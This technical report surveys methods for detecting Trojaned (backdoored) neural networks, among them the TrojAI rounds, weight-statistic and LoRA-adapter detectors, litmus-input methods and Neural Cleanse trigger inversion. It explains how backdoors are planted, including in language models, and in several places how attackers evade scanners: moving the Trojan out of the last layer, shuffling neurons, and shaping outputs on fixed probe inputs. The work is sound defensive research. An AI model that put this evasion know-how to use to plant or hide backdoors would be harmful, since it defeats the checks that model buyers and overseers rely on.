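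The evaluators sometimes accidentally made a trigger too easy to find. In the clearest case, the language-model round of April 2024, they trained models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model that had seen this phrase many times in training would complete it as soon as someone typed "mercury", which revealed the trigger. The evaluators then changed the response instead of the trigger, using another language model to write poisoned responses that, for example, answer the question properly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. The Trojaned models invented new advertisements to suit new questions, so a detector could no longer look for one fixed output.

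The evaluators also made some rounds hard on purpose. Before the November 2023 round on Android malware, they tested existing detectors against several kinds of attack. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one attack. Pretesting keeps a round from being trivial, but it also makes the scores depend on which attacks the evaluators picked, and a real attacker might choose easier or harder ones.

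### Starting weights, reference models and ordinary errors

How the evaluators train a model can affect detection as much as the trigger does. Two networks trained from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so weights at the same position in the two networks may not correspond. Fine-tuned copies of one public model largely keep the same order, so a detector can compare them weight by weight.

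Reese and colleagues write that the programme trained models from scratch whenever it could, to make the problem harder and more realistic. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) state in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that most TrojAI rounds used fine-tuned copies of a common model. The dates help reconcile the two accounts, because Huster and colleagues worked mainly with rounds from 2022 onwards, when the models were larger and training from scratch took more computation.

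Detectors that read weights can perform very differently on fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. Reese and colleagues report that one such detector had a ROC-AUC between 0.96 and 1.0 on the three architectures in the fine-tuned image round of September 2022. On four sets of models trained from scratch for another contest, it scored 1.0 on one and between 0.44 and 0.71 on the other three. The tasks and triggers also differed, so starting weights can't explain the whole gap. But sorting the weights by size, which removes the dependence on order, raised the three low scores to between 0.87 and 1.0, which suggests that starting weights explain much of the gap. Methods that search for triggers, by contrast, worked better on models trained from scratch.

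The number of reference models changed just as sharply. The sentiment round of March 2021 had 1,656. The next round, in April, had nearly as many test models but only 48 reference models. Later rounds mostly stayed below 300, and in an extreme case a team received one clean model and one Trojaned one. The evaluators wanted detectors that a user could adapt to a new kind of model without first training a thousand example models. Having few reference models is closer to what an agency would face, and it makes detection harder for methods that learn from examples how clean and Trojaned models differ.

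To separate Trojans from ordinary errors, the evaluators relied on high accuracy and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer looks for slight alterations to pictures that fool the network, adds the altered pictures to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats the process. This makes the network harder to fool by accident, so a patch that still fools it is more likely to be a planted trigger.

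Some evidence suggests that adversarial training affected detection, but it is hard to interpret. Analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used a program that looks for causal links in data to study the image round of February 2021 and a text round. In both rounds, the program linked the adversarial training settings to the best detector's scores. In the image round, Trojaned models trained with the middle of three settings were slightly easier to detect than those trained with either of the others. The analysts think that adversarial training may make triggers harder to reconstruct, as another research group had found with a related technique. Adversarial training was meant to reduce false alarms on clean models, but the analysts looked only at Trojaned models, so their analysis can't show whether it did.

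In a separate analysis of the February 2021 round, the network's architecture and the source of the background photographs each changed detection accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The share of training pictures with the trigger changed it by about 8 points. A larger share made detection harder, which is surprising because more pictures with the trigger might be expected to leave a clearer trace. The evaluators suggest that frequent, consistent changes are harder to detect than rare or large ones, but this is tentative because several other settings varied at the same time.

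### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

The 2019 announcement set the goal for every stage at half the cross-entropy that guessing would score. Guessing means giving every model the same probability of having a Trojan, equal to the share of models that have one. If half the models have Trojans, guessing scores 0.693, so the goal is 0.347. If 2% have Trojans, the guess is 0.02 for every model, which scores 0.02 × 3.912 + 0.98 × 0.020, or about 0.098, so the goal is 0.049.

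A detector would barely reach 0.347 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 71% on every model. So would one that is right 89% of the time and always states its answer with 89% confidence.

The goal for rare Trojans allows far fewer confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of containing a Trojan, the penalty is 6.9. Across 1,000 models, a score of 0.347 allows a total penalty of 347, or about 50 such mistakes if every other answer is perfect. A score of 0.049 allows a total of 49, or about seven mistakes.

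Research teams soon found that they could improve their scores without getting better at telling clean models from Trojaned ones. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being Trojaned instead of 0.999, it is just as wrong, but its cross-entropy penalty falls from 6.9 to 2.3. Teams therefore capped their probabilities or used only a few values. In the image round of September 2022, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

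The most extreme case came in round 12, which tested PDF malware detectors in December 2022. One team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions, which used a fuller range of values, had the best ROC-AUC of the round, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

One can work out what the two-valued detector probably did. The test set had 120 models. If 60 had Trojans, both of its scores fit a detector that gave 0.92 to all 60 and also to 5 of the 60 clean models:

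Cross-entropy = (60 × 0.083 + 5 × 2.526) ÷ 120 = 0.147

ROC-AUC = (55 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 60 = 0.958

The second line counts a tie as half a success, since five clean models have the same score as the Trojaned ones. No threshold separates those five false alarms from the real Trojans, so an operator could do nothing about them. With the other detector, the operator could move the threshold to get either fewer false alarms or fewer missed Trojans. The two-valued detector was also risky, because an output of exactly 0 for a single Trojaned model would have made the penalty infinite.

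The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure so that teams would work on separating Trojaned models from clean ones rather than on adjusting probabilities. That was a reasonable choice for comparing research methods, though the user of a winning detector still has to find a threshold. But probabilities tuned to a test set in which half the models are Trojaned would mislead an agency whose models are nearly all clean.

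### The planned stages and the rounds that took place

The 2019 announcement gave six example stages. Five of them had 1,000 test models, and three had Trojans in only 2% of the models. One stage offered three reference models, all clean, so a detector would have had no Trojaned examples to learn from. Another used audio classifiers. The U.S. Army Research Office said it would settle the details as the detectors improved.

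The actual rounds became harder in other ways. The evaluators cut the number of reference models and made the triggers more complex, much as planned, and they varied the models much more than planned. But no round covered audio, and there is no sign of a round in which 2% of the models had Trojans.

Evaluators probably avoid making Trojans rare partly because they would have to train many more models. To test a detector on 50 Trojaned models, they would need 2,500 models at a Trojan rate of 2%, but only 100 at a rate of 50%. For image classifiers, training the extra 2,400 would take 12,000 to 24,000 GPU hours. A balanced set can also show how a detector would perform when Trojans are rare, because evaluators can measure the true and false positive rates on it and then calculate the number of alarms for any other share of Trojaned models.

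A test set can measure a low false positive rate only if it has enough clean models. In a test set of 504, about 252 are clean, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.4%. The evaluators couldn't tell a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% from one that never raises a false alarm. The planned set with 980 clean models would have measured low rates more precisely, which matters when almost every model in the queue is clean.

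### Other benchmarks

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, is the most similar competition to a TrojAI round. As in TrojAI, entrants had to sort clean models from Trojaned ones. The organisers designed the Trojans to evade detection. The challenge had four image tasks, each with a single architecture and 250 labelled training models, half of them Trojaned. The organisers trained every model from random weights.

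The test models are also public, but without their labels. Anyone can run a detector on them for as long as they like, on any hardware, so a good result doesn't show that the detector is fast. Without the labels, Huster and colleagues later had to set aside 10% of the training models, or 25 per task, as a substitute test set, and repeat this several times to get a stable average.

The 2023 challenge switched to language models and changed the unit of scoring from models to triggers. Entrants knew that the models they received contained many Trojans, and had to find the triggers. The scores measure how many triggers a method can recover, but not how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

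TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench are software toolkits more than fixed sets of models. Researchers use them to run many published attacks against many published defences under the same conditions. Each test usually pairs one attack with one defence, and typically measures how much the defence lowers the attack success rate and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy. The results help researchers choose a defence, but they don't replace testing on a large set of unfamiliar models with hidden labels and a time limit.

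The Rayan contest allowed detectors a minute per model and scored them by plain accuracy. According to Nafisi and colleagues, each detector received the model and 1% of its clean training data. Attackers could interfere with both the training data and the training process, and some triggers varied between inputs. These conditions were hard enough that the published method Nafisi and colleagues started from was right only about 60% of the time.

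Research papers often use much smaller sets. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) begins with 50 clean and 50 poisoned models and keeps 10 of each for testing. A harder version adds models that the attacker has adapted to avoid detection, which brings the test set to 25 of each. For training, it accepts adapted models with an attack success rate as low as 25%, including some weak Trojans that a stricter benchmark might exclude. To test how a detector performs with few reference models, the researchers drew 28 at random from a pool of 180, repeated this 500 times and averaged the results. Repeated draws show how much a result depends on which reference models are available, without training more models.

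Another way to save money is to use tiny networks. Huster and colleagues trained their own clean and poisoned classifiers (400 in all, according to Reese and colleagues) to classify small pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. Because the models were so cheap, they could train a detector on models with one trigger and test it on models with the other. But a network of three or five layers has far fewer places to hide a Trojan than the models an agency would buy.

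## Fast detectors: reading the weights or asking a few fixed questions

The fastest Trojan detectors either read only the model's stored weights or run the model on a few fixed inputs and examine the outputs, without searching for a trigger. In most cases the software reduces the model to a list of numbers and passes the list to a small classifier, which returns the probability that the model has a Trojan. This usually takes between a millisecond and a few seconds, because the developers did most of the computing earlier, when they trained the classifier on reference models.

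### From a file of weights to a probability

A network stores its weights in tensors, which are tables of numbers with one or more dimensions. The team from the International Computer Science Institute, one of TrojAI's lead contractors, analysed them in three steps:

1. Flatten each tensor into a plain list, or into a two-dimensional matrix for calculations that need one.
2. Compute statistics for each tensor. These include the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, norms (which measure the overall size of the weights) and singular values.
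3. Feed all the statistics to a classifier, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), which the team has trained on labelled reference models.

A weight matrix amplifies some combinations of inputs more than others, and its singular values are the amplification factors. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is √10. The stable rank is the square of that norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, here 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1. A stable rank close to 1 means that the layer amplifies one combination of inputs much more than any other, which might happen if a Trojan has added one very strong response to the layer.

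The team could compute these figures for a whole layer or for each channel (one of the parallel filters in an image-processing layer). Per-channel figures can reveal a change that averaging over the layer would hide, but they make the list much longer.

A single statistic is rarely enough to detect a Trojan. Huster and colleagues tested the average weight norm on image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, because a Trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger and might therefore have larger weights. The average norm did no better than chance, but a random forest given the norm of each tensor separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms evidently carry some information about poisoning, though Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why.

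### Traces in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is the one place where there is a fairly clear account of the trace. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, start from how this layer learns. It has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies that row by the features from the previous layer and adds up the results. In most networks the features can't be negative, because the step before replaces negative values with zero. Each training example changes the row for class *i* by

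change in row *i* = η × (*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × *z*

where *z* is the list of features, *pᵢ* is the probability the network currently gives class *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if the example has that label and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. The bracket is positive only for examples with label *i*. In a clean model, the "speed limit" row therefore grows only on the features of speed limit signs, and shrinks a little on the features of everything else.

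Now suppose a sticky note makes the model classify any sign as a speed limit sign. The poisoned training set contains stop signs, yield signs and all the other signs with sticky notes on them and the label "speed limit". These signs still have most of the features of their original classes, so training increases the weights for those features in the "speed limit" row. That row ends up with a higher average weight than the others.

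Fields and colleagues look for such a row with Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample:

*Q* = (largest average − second largest) ÷ (largest average − smallest)

For example, a classifier with eight classes might have rows with averages of −0.010, −0.008, −0.006, −0.005, −0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and 0.020. *Q* is then 0.018 ÷ 0.030, or 0.60. With eight values, a *Q* above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the probable target. The basic version needs no example inputs or reference models.

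Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 Trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI models. For triggers that were coloured patches, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the Trojans and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. For Instagram-style filters, the paper gives two different miss rates at a 9% false-alarm rate, 2% in the text and 16% in the table. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same models they used to measure the errors, so the error rates would probably be somewhat higher on new models.

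The explanation assumes a trigger that works on every class. If it works only on stop signs, the target row gains the features of one extra class, and the trace should be fainter. The test can also fail when the target row was unusually low before the attack, as it did on one age-recognition model.

A much larger retest gave weaker results. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a version of the last-layer test on 1,200 Trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers, after tuning its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. The test took 0.23 milliseconds per model but caught only 64% of the Trojans and flagged 11% of the clean models. It worked very well on some architectures and failed on others. In some of the Trojaned models, the target row's average was ordinary, but the target class had a high bias (a constant added to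 its score) or an unusual spread of weights.

Yu and colleagues therefore built DFBScanner, which uses 62 measures of the last layer. For each combination of architecture and dataset, it keeps the most useful measures, combines them into one score per class, and checks whether the pattern of scores resembles that of an average clean model. It detected 97% of the Trojans, flagged 0.95% of the clean models, and took about 1 millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a larger set of models, it flagged 4.2% of the 382 clean ones.

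The 1 millisecond scan time doesn't include loading the weights. TrojAI's image classifiers average 154 megabytes, so a drive that reads 500 megabytes a second takes 0.3 seconds to load one, about 300 times as long as the scan. A faster detector would therefore make almost no difference to the number of models scanned in a day.

DFBScanner also needed a lot of preparation. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 Trojaned models to choose its measures and thresholds. They then tried dropping the thresholds and flagging the outliers in a batch of models instead. In one trial, this caught 51 of 54 Trojaned models with no false alarms among 382 clean ones. TrojAI's rules would not have allowed this comparison between models.

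An attacker who knows that DFBScanner reads only the last layer can train the Trojan into the earlier layers instead. Yu and colleagues did this by taking the last layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed during training. DFBScanner then caught 12% of the Trojaned models on one dataset and 2.5% on the other. This method lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9, which many attackers would probably accept.

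### The order of the neurons

The linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues uses individual weights from throughout the network instead of summary statistics. If the 4,017th weight in a certain tensor tends to be higher in Trojaned models than in clean ones, that weight alone is a weak detector, and its ROC-AUC on the reference models measures how good it is. The software picks the 25 tensors that best separate clean from Trojaned models, then picks the 1,000 weights within them whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction. A logistic regression multiplies each chosen weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability.

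If the models are all fine-tuned from one public original, the software first subtracts the original's weights so it compares only the changes. It also divides each tensor by its standard deviation so a model with larger weights overall doesn't look suspicious for that reason alone.

This method works only if the 4,017th weight has the same role in every model, and in models trained from scratch it usually doesn't. For example, suppose a network has two neurons in its middle layer. For a positive input *x*, the first neuron computes 3*x* and the second computes *x*, and the output is 2 times the first plus 5 times the second, or 11*x*. If the two neurons swap places, along with their connections, the output is still 11*x*, but the file stores the first layer's weights as (1, 3) instead of (3, 1). A layer with 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

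To fix this, Huster and colleagues sort the weights in each tensor by size. Both versions of the tiny network then have the first layer (1, 3) and the second layer (2, 5), so they look identical, as they should. But sorting discards which weights belong together. A network that multiplied the first neuron by 5 and the second by 2 would output 17*x* but have the same sorted lists.

The table shows the effect on the detector's ROC-AUC. The first four sets come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and the last three from TrojAI's September 2022 round.

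| Starting weights | Architecture | Images | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Random | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | Vision transformer | Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | ResNet | Street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
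| Fine-tuned | Vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting makes the detector work when the neurons are in different orders, but makes it worse when they already line up. It is unclear how much worse. The sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the TrojAI leaderboard for the same fine-tuned round, and Huster and colleagues don't explain why the separate results for each architecture are so much lower.

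Even for fine-tuned models, an unsorted detector relies on the attacker not shuffling the neurons, which anyone who can edit the file can do without changing the model's behaviour. A scanner could try to restore the order by matching neurons to the public original, but when Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, it did not reliably beat sorting.

Many summary statistics, such as the mean of a layer's weights or its singular values, avoid the problem because they don't depend on the order of the neurons. SRI International, another TrojAI contractor, tried to keep more detail by designing a neural network that takes raw weight matrices as input and gives the same output for any order of the neurons. On the PDF malware detectors of round 12, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for SRI's detector based on histograms of the weights. But it needs so much memory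 that it could not process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a GPU with 24 gigabytes.

### Running times in TrojAI

Published running times exist for the International Computer Science Institute's detector in seven TrojAI rounds, each given as a total for all the models in the round. The last column below is that total divided by the number of models in the withheld test set, assuming the total covers that set once. For the last two rounds, the test sets themselves were also inferred, by matching dates.

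| Round | Task of the models | ROC-AUC | Total time (seconds) | Test models | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware detection | 0.99 | 613 | 120 | 5.1 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 123,545 | 185 | 668 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 616 | 238 | 2.6 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 2,974 | 240 | 12.4 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1,002 | 296 | 3.4 |
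| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 719 | 120 | 6.0 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 540 | 48 | 11.3 |

In six of the seven rounds, the detector took between 3 and 12 seconds per model, far below the 86.4-second budget. Much of that time was probably spent starting the detector afresh for each model, as NIST's server did. The PDF malware detectors it scanned average only 170 kilobytes each, and a computer can calculate every statistic for a file that small in a fraction of a second.

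Round 13 is the exception. At 668 seconds per model, an agency would need eight machines to scan 1,000 a day. The detector was slower in this round because it extracted many more features, including eigenvalues for numerous tensors, which the team obtained from singular value decompositions. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, computing a full set of singular values takes on the order of a billion steps, compared with about a million for a mean, which requires only one pass through the weights. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the question-answering models of round 15 are about twice as large on average and took only 12 seconds each.

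Even with the extra computation, the detector reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.75. The computation may still have helped, because Huster and colleagues' linear classifier, which uses no singular values, scored 0.52 in the same round. The test models in that round differed from the reference models in their triggers and in other ways, which hurts any detector that learns from examples. The only method that scored above 0.8 searched for triggers.

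Speed and accuracy didn't go together in the other rounds either. In round 18, the detector took about 11 seconds per model and had the lowest ROC-AUC of the seven. Its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being Trojaned, so it must have been confidently wrong about some models.

### A few fixed inputs

A detector can also be fast if it runs the model only a few times. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) describes ULP, which feeds up to ten specially made images to every model it scans. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, ten images produce 430 output scores, and a second, simple classifier turns those into a probability that the model has a Trojan.

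Developers train the images and the classifier together on a set of reference models. The software calculates how a small change to any pixel would affect the verdict on each reference model, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the verdicts more accurate. The images stay fixed after training.

A scan took 10 to 20 milliseconds on a P100, a GPU older than NIST's V100s. With ten trained images, the ROC-AUC was 1.0 for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It was 0.90 and 0.96 for two kinds of traffic-sign classifier and 0.92 for a task with 200 classes. Ten untrained images of random noise did much worse, with 0.86 on the digits and 0.54 to 0.59 on the other tasks.

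Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each image becomes a collage of trigger-like patterns, some of which will set off a Trojaned network. The test triggers were not among those used for training, which gives this explanation some support. But all the triggers in each experiment were the same size. When the researchers trained the images on 7-by-7-pixel triggers and tested them on 5-by-5-pixel ones, the ROC-AUC on traffic signs was 0.83.

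MNTD, the method in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, also uses ten trained inputs. To prepare for unknown attacks, it adds a step that draws a random trigger shape, position, pattern, transparency and target class for each Trojaned reference model, so that the classifier trains on a wide variety of Trojans. The average ROC-AUC was about 0.97 across tasks with images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. It stayed above 0.98 for Trojans that shift every class to the next one, although none of the reference models had a Trojan of that kind.

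MNTD's reference models don't need to be accurate. The researchers trained them on a small data sample, and on CIFAR-10 they were right only 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models under test. Using such models makes MNTD less work to prepare. MNTD also needs only the outputs of the model under test, so a buyer could use it even if the supplier won't hand over the model.

Most of these results come from small networks that share an architecture with the reference models. MNTD's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on larger cat-versus-dog classifiers whose architectures were missing from the reference set. ULP's ROC-AUC in TrojAI's first round was lower, at 0.59.

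Attackers who have a copy of the detector can train a Trojaned model to produce clean-looking outputs on its fixed inputs, and both research groups found that this works. The MNTD researchers responded with a version that draws a new random classifier and then trains new inputs to match it. Against attackers who knew the method but not the random draw, the ROC-AUC was between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task. A new draw takes little compute compared with training the reference models, which the operator can reuse, and one draw can be used for a whole batch of models.

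Later detectors still use a few quick runs but measure something more specific than the raw outputs. SRI's detector for reinforcement learning agents runs each agent on ordinary scenes and calculates how much its decisions would change if each part of the scene changed slightly. Lava strongly deters a clean agent but may not strongly deter a Trojaned one. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the lava round of July 2023 without searching for the trigger.

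### Adapters and other fine-tuned models

Recent work on weight analysis focuses on language models fine-tuned from public models. The changes made by fine-tuning are especially easy to isolate in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many developers share instead of a whole model. For each weight matrix it modifies, an adapter stores two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the user's software adds their product *BA* to the original weights. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, an adapter with an inner dimension of 16 stores about 65,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

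Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics from the singular values of the change to each of four attention matrices, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. A logistic regression on those 20 numbers classified every test adapter correctly for three families of language model with 2 to 3 billion weights. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the size of *BA*, adjusted for the dimensions of each matrix, was enough to separate Trojaned from clean adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

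Perfect scores like these call for some caution, because the size of a change also depends on how long the developer trained and at what step size. If a supplier's clean adapters were trained for longer than the reference adapters, a detector that relies on size could flag them all.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, obtained very different results with a method that uses no Trojaned reference models. A script compares a fine-tuned model with its original and writes one page listing the words that the weight changes affect most. A large language model then reads the page together with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main test Trojan was in a code-writing model with 270 million weights. When the trigger was present, the code it wrote sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

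The reader flagged 40 of 47 Trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the change of address was intended, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47. It also missed all 48 Trojaned LoRA adapters and every Trojan that changed only one character of the address. A short rule-based script that read the same page did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

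A few fixed inputs worked better. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks, twelve runs in all, and listed the words that had become more likely. With that list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. So this Trojan slightly changed the model's behaviour even on ordinary inputs, enough for a comparison with the original to detect it in most cases.

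The failure on adapters is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in the two adapter studies. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues was trained on labelled examples of Trojaned adapters, so it could learn whatever distinguished them. Bulut's script had only clean examples for comparison and searched for affected words. The Trojans also differed. An agency without a collection of Trojaned adapters shouldn't count on matching the perfect scores.

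### What the speed costs

Producing the reference models used to train the detector takes the most compute. Huster and colleagues found that their classifier generally needs about 50 reference models for each architecture. Training 50 image classifiers at 5 to 10 GPU hours each takes 250 to 500 GPU hours. Spread over 1,000 scans, this preparation adds 15 to 30 minutes of GPU time per model, far more than the scan itself. The added time falls below 86.4 seconds per model only after more than 10,000 scans of the same kind of model.

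With too few reference models, a detector can pick weights that separate clean from Trojaned models only by chance. Suppose a network has 10 million weights and the developers have 25 clean and 25 Trojaned reference models. Even if no weight were related to the Trojan, nearly 3,000 would reach a ROC-AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance, so a detector that picks the best 1,000 weights could pick only these. With 125 models of each kind, practically no weights would reach those values by chance. Using held-out reference models to choose the tensors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

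Larger models make the problem worse, since they have more weights to choose from and each reference model takes more compute to train. Trojans may also be harder to detect in them. In a small network that needs all its capacity for its main task, a Trojan has to disturb weights that task depends on, while in a large network with a simple task it can be spread over many small changes. The International Computer Science Institute's team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern in question-answering models, where Trojans were harder to detect in RoBERTa than in the less complex Electra and DistilBERT.

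Neither result shows how much is due to hiding, because the larger models also gave the detector more features to learn from the same number of examples, and their architectures differed. The work on adapters suggests that size matters less when the scanner can subtract a known original. Bulut's method found 9 of 9 Trojans in a model with 1 billion weights and 40 of 47 in the one with 270 million, though nine is too few to show that detection improves with size.

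Fast detectors also give an operator little evidence. A typical result is a probability of 0.93, with no account of what the model would do wrong or when. If an agency rejects an expensive model on that basis, the supplier can reasonably object that the detector was wrong. Some methods provide a little more evidence. The last-layer tests identify the suspected target class, and Bulut's reader correctly described the change of address in all 40 models it correctly flagged. But none of these methods recovers the trigger, so the agency can't settle the dispute by setting off the Trojan.

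## Trigger inversion: searching for the input that sets off the Trojan

In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model give one particular wrong answer. If the search succeeds, an agency can add the suspected trigger to new pictures and watch the model fail. A supplier would find that much harder to dispute than a probability alone. The drawback is that a search usually takes minutes of computing time and can take weeks.

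### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the method that many later detectors build on. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign as a speed limit sign takes a large change, such as pasting a speed limit sign over most of the picture. If the model has the sticky-note Trojan, a patch the size of the note is enough. So the smallest change that sends every picture to the Trojan's target class can't be larger than the trigger, while the smallest change for each of the other classes should be much larger.

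The software treats each class in turn as the possible target. It represents a trial trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original. The picture with the trigger on it is

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. A real sticker either covers a spot or doesn't, but allowing values in between lets the software calculate gradients, which show how slightly changing each number would affect the result. The software can then improve the whole trigger step by step instead of trying shapes one at a time.

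For a target class *t*, the software looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ · |*m*|

over a set of clean pictures. Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output, and ℓ is the cross-entropy between that output and the target class, which is small when the model confidently answers *t*. The second term, |*m*|, is the sum of all the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels covered. Without it, the search could simply paint a picture of the target class over everything. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the software adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still change to class *t*.

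This produces one mask for each class. To decide whether any of them is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The software flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

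Suppose a classifier has nine classes, with masks of 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median is 80. The distances from the median are 60, 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and their median is 10. The class with the 20-pixel mask has an index of 60 ÷ 14.8, or 4.0, so the software flags it. The class with the 60-pixel mask has an index of only 1.3.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six Trojaned models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every Trojaned model and below 2 for every clean one. In a Trojaned face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the software found the right target but also flagged 23 classes that had no Trojan. That isn't surprising, because a normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 classes past the threshold by chance.

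The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they weren't copies of the planted ones. For a 576-pixel white square, the search returned a 171-pixel mask. Two of the models came from a different attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. In one of them, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found a 311-pixel mask in a different part of the picture. An agency could use a recovered trigger to demonstrate the fault, but shouldn't expect it to look like the attacker's.

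Neural Cleanse did much worse on TrojAI's models. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, it classified 72% of the round 1 reference models correctly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.73. The researchers attribute this to its spending as much effort on clean classes as on the real target, and often ending up with small patches of natural features that behave like triggers. The outlier rule probably contributes too, since those models have only five classes and a median of five numbers is an unreliable basis for calling one of them abnormal.

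### Where the time goes

The cost of a search is roughly

time per model = candidate targets × optimisation steps × time per step

In each step, the computer runs a batch of clean images through the network and backpropagates to compute the gradients. This takes longer with a larger network or more images. The candidates are the possible target classes if the trigger works on images from every class, and all source-target pairs if it works on images from only one.

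The table assumes that all the steps for one candidate take 5 seconds together.

| Classes | Candidates, trigger works on every class | Time | Candidates, trigger works on one class | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 seconds | 20 | 100 seconds |
| 25 | 25 | 125 seconds | 600 | 50 minutes |
| 120 | 120 | 10 minutes | 14,280 | 19.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 minutes | 999,000 | 58 days |

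A detector can run 17 such searches within the 86.4-second budget. That is enough for a model with 17 classes if the trigger works on inputs from every class, but for only four classes if the detector has to try every pair of source and target classes. The classifiers in TrojAI's second round had between 5 and 25 classes.

Five seconds is also optimistic for older hardware. On an Nvidia Titan X, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. Trying all 1.6 million pairs at that speed would take about nine months. For a larger network with 2,622 classes, they estimated that the full search would take up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per class.

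### Searching fewer classes

Wang and colleagues noticed that the first few steps of a search already give a rough trigger, and the rest mostly refine it. So they stopped all the searches early, then finished only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 classes chosen at random. They needed the random classes to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This shortcut reduced the time for the face-recognition model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

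The shortcut fails if the real target looks unpromising at the start. In one round 2 model with 14 classes, the target's trigger was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a detector that kept only the best five classes dropped it. Across the four image rounds, the detector with early selection classified only 58% of the models correctly.

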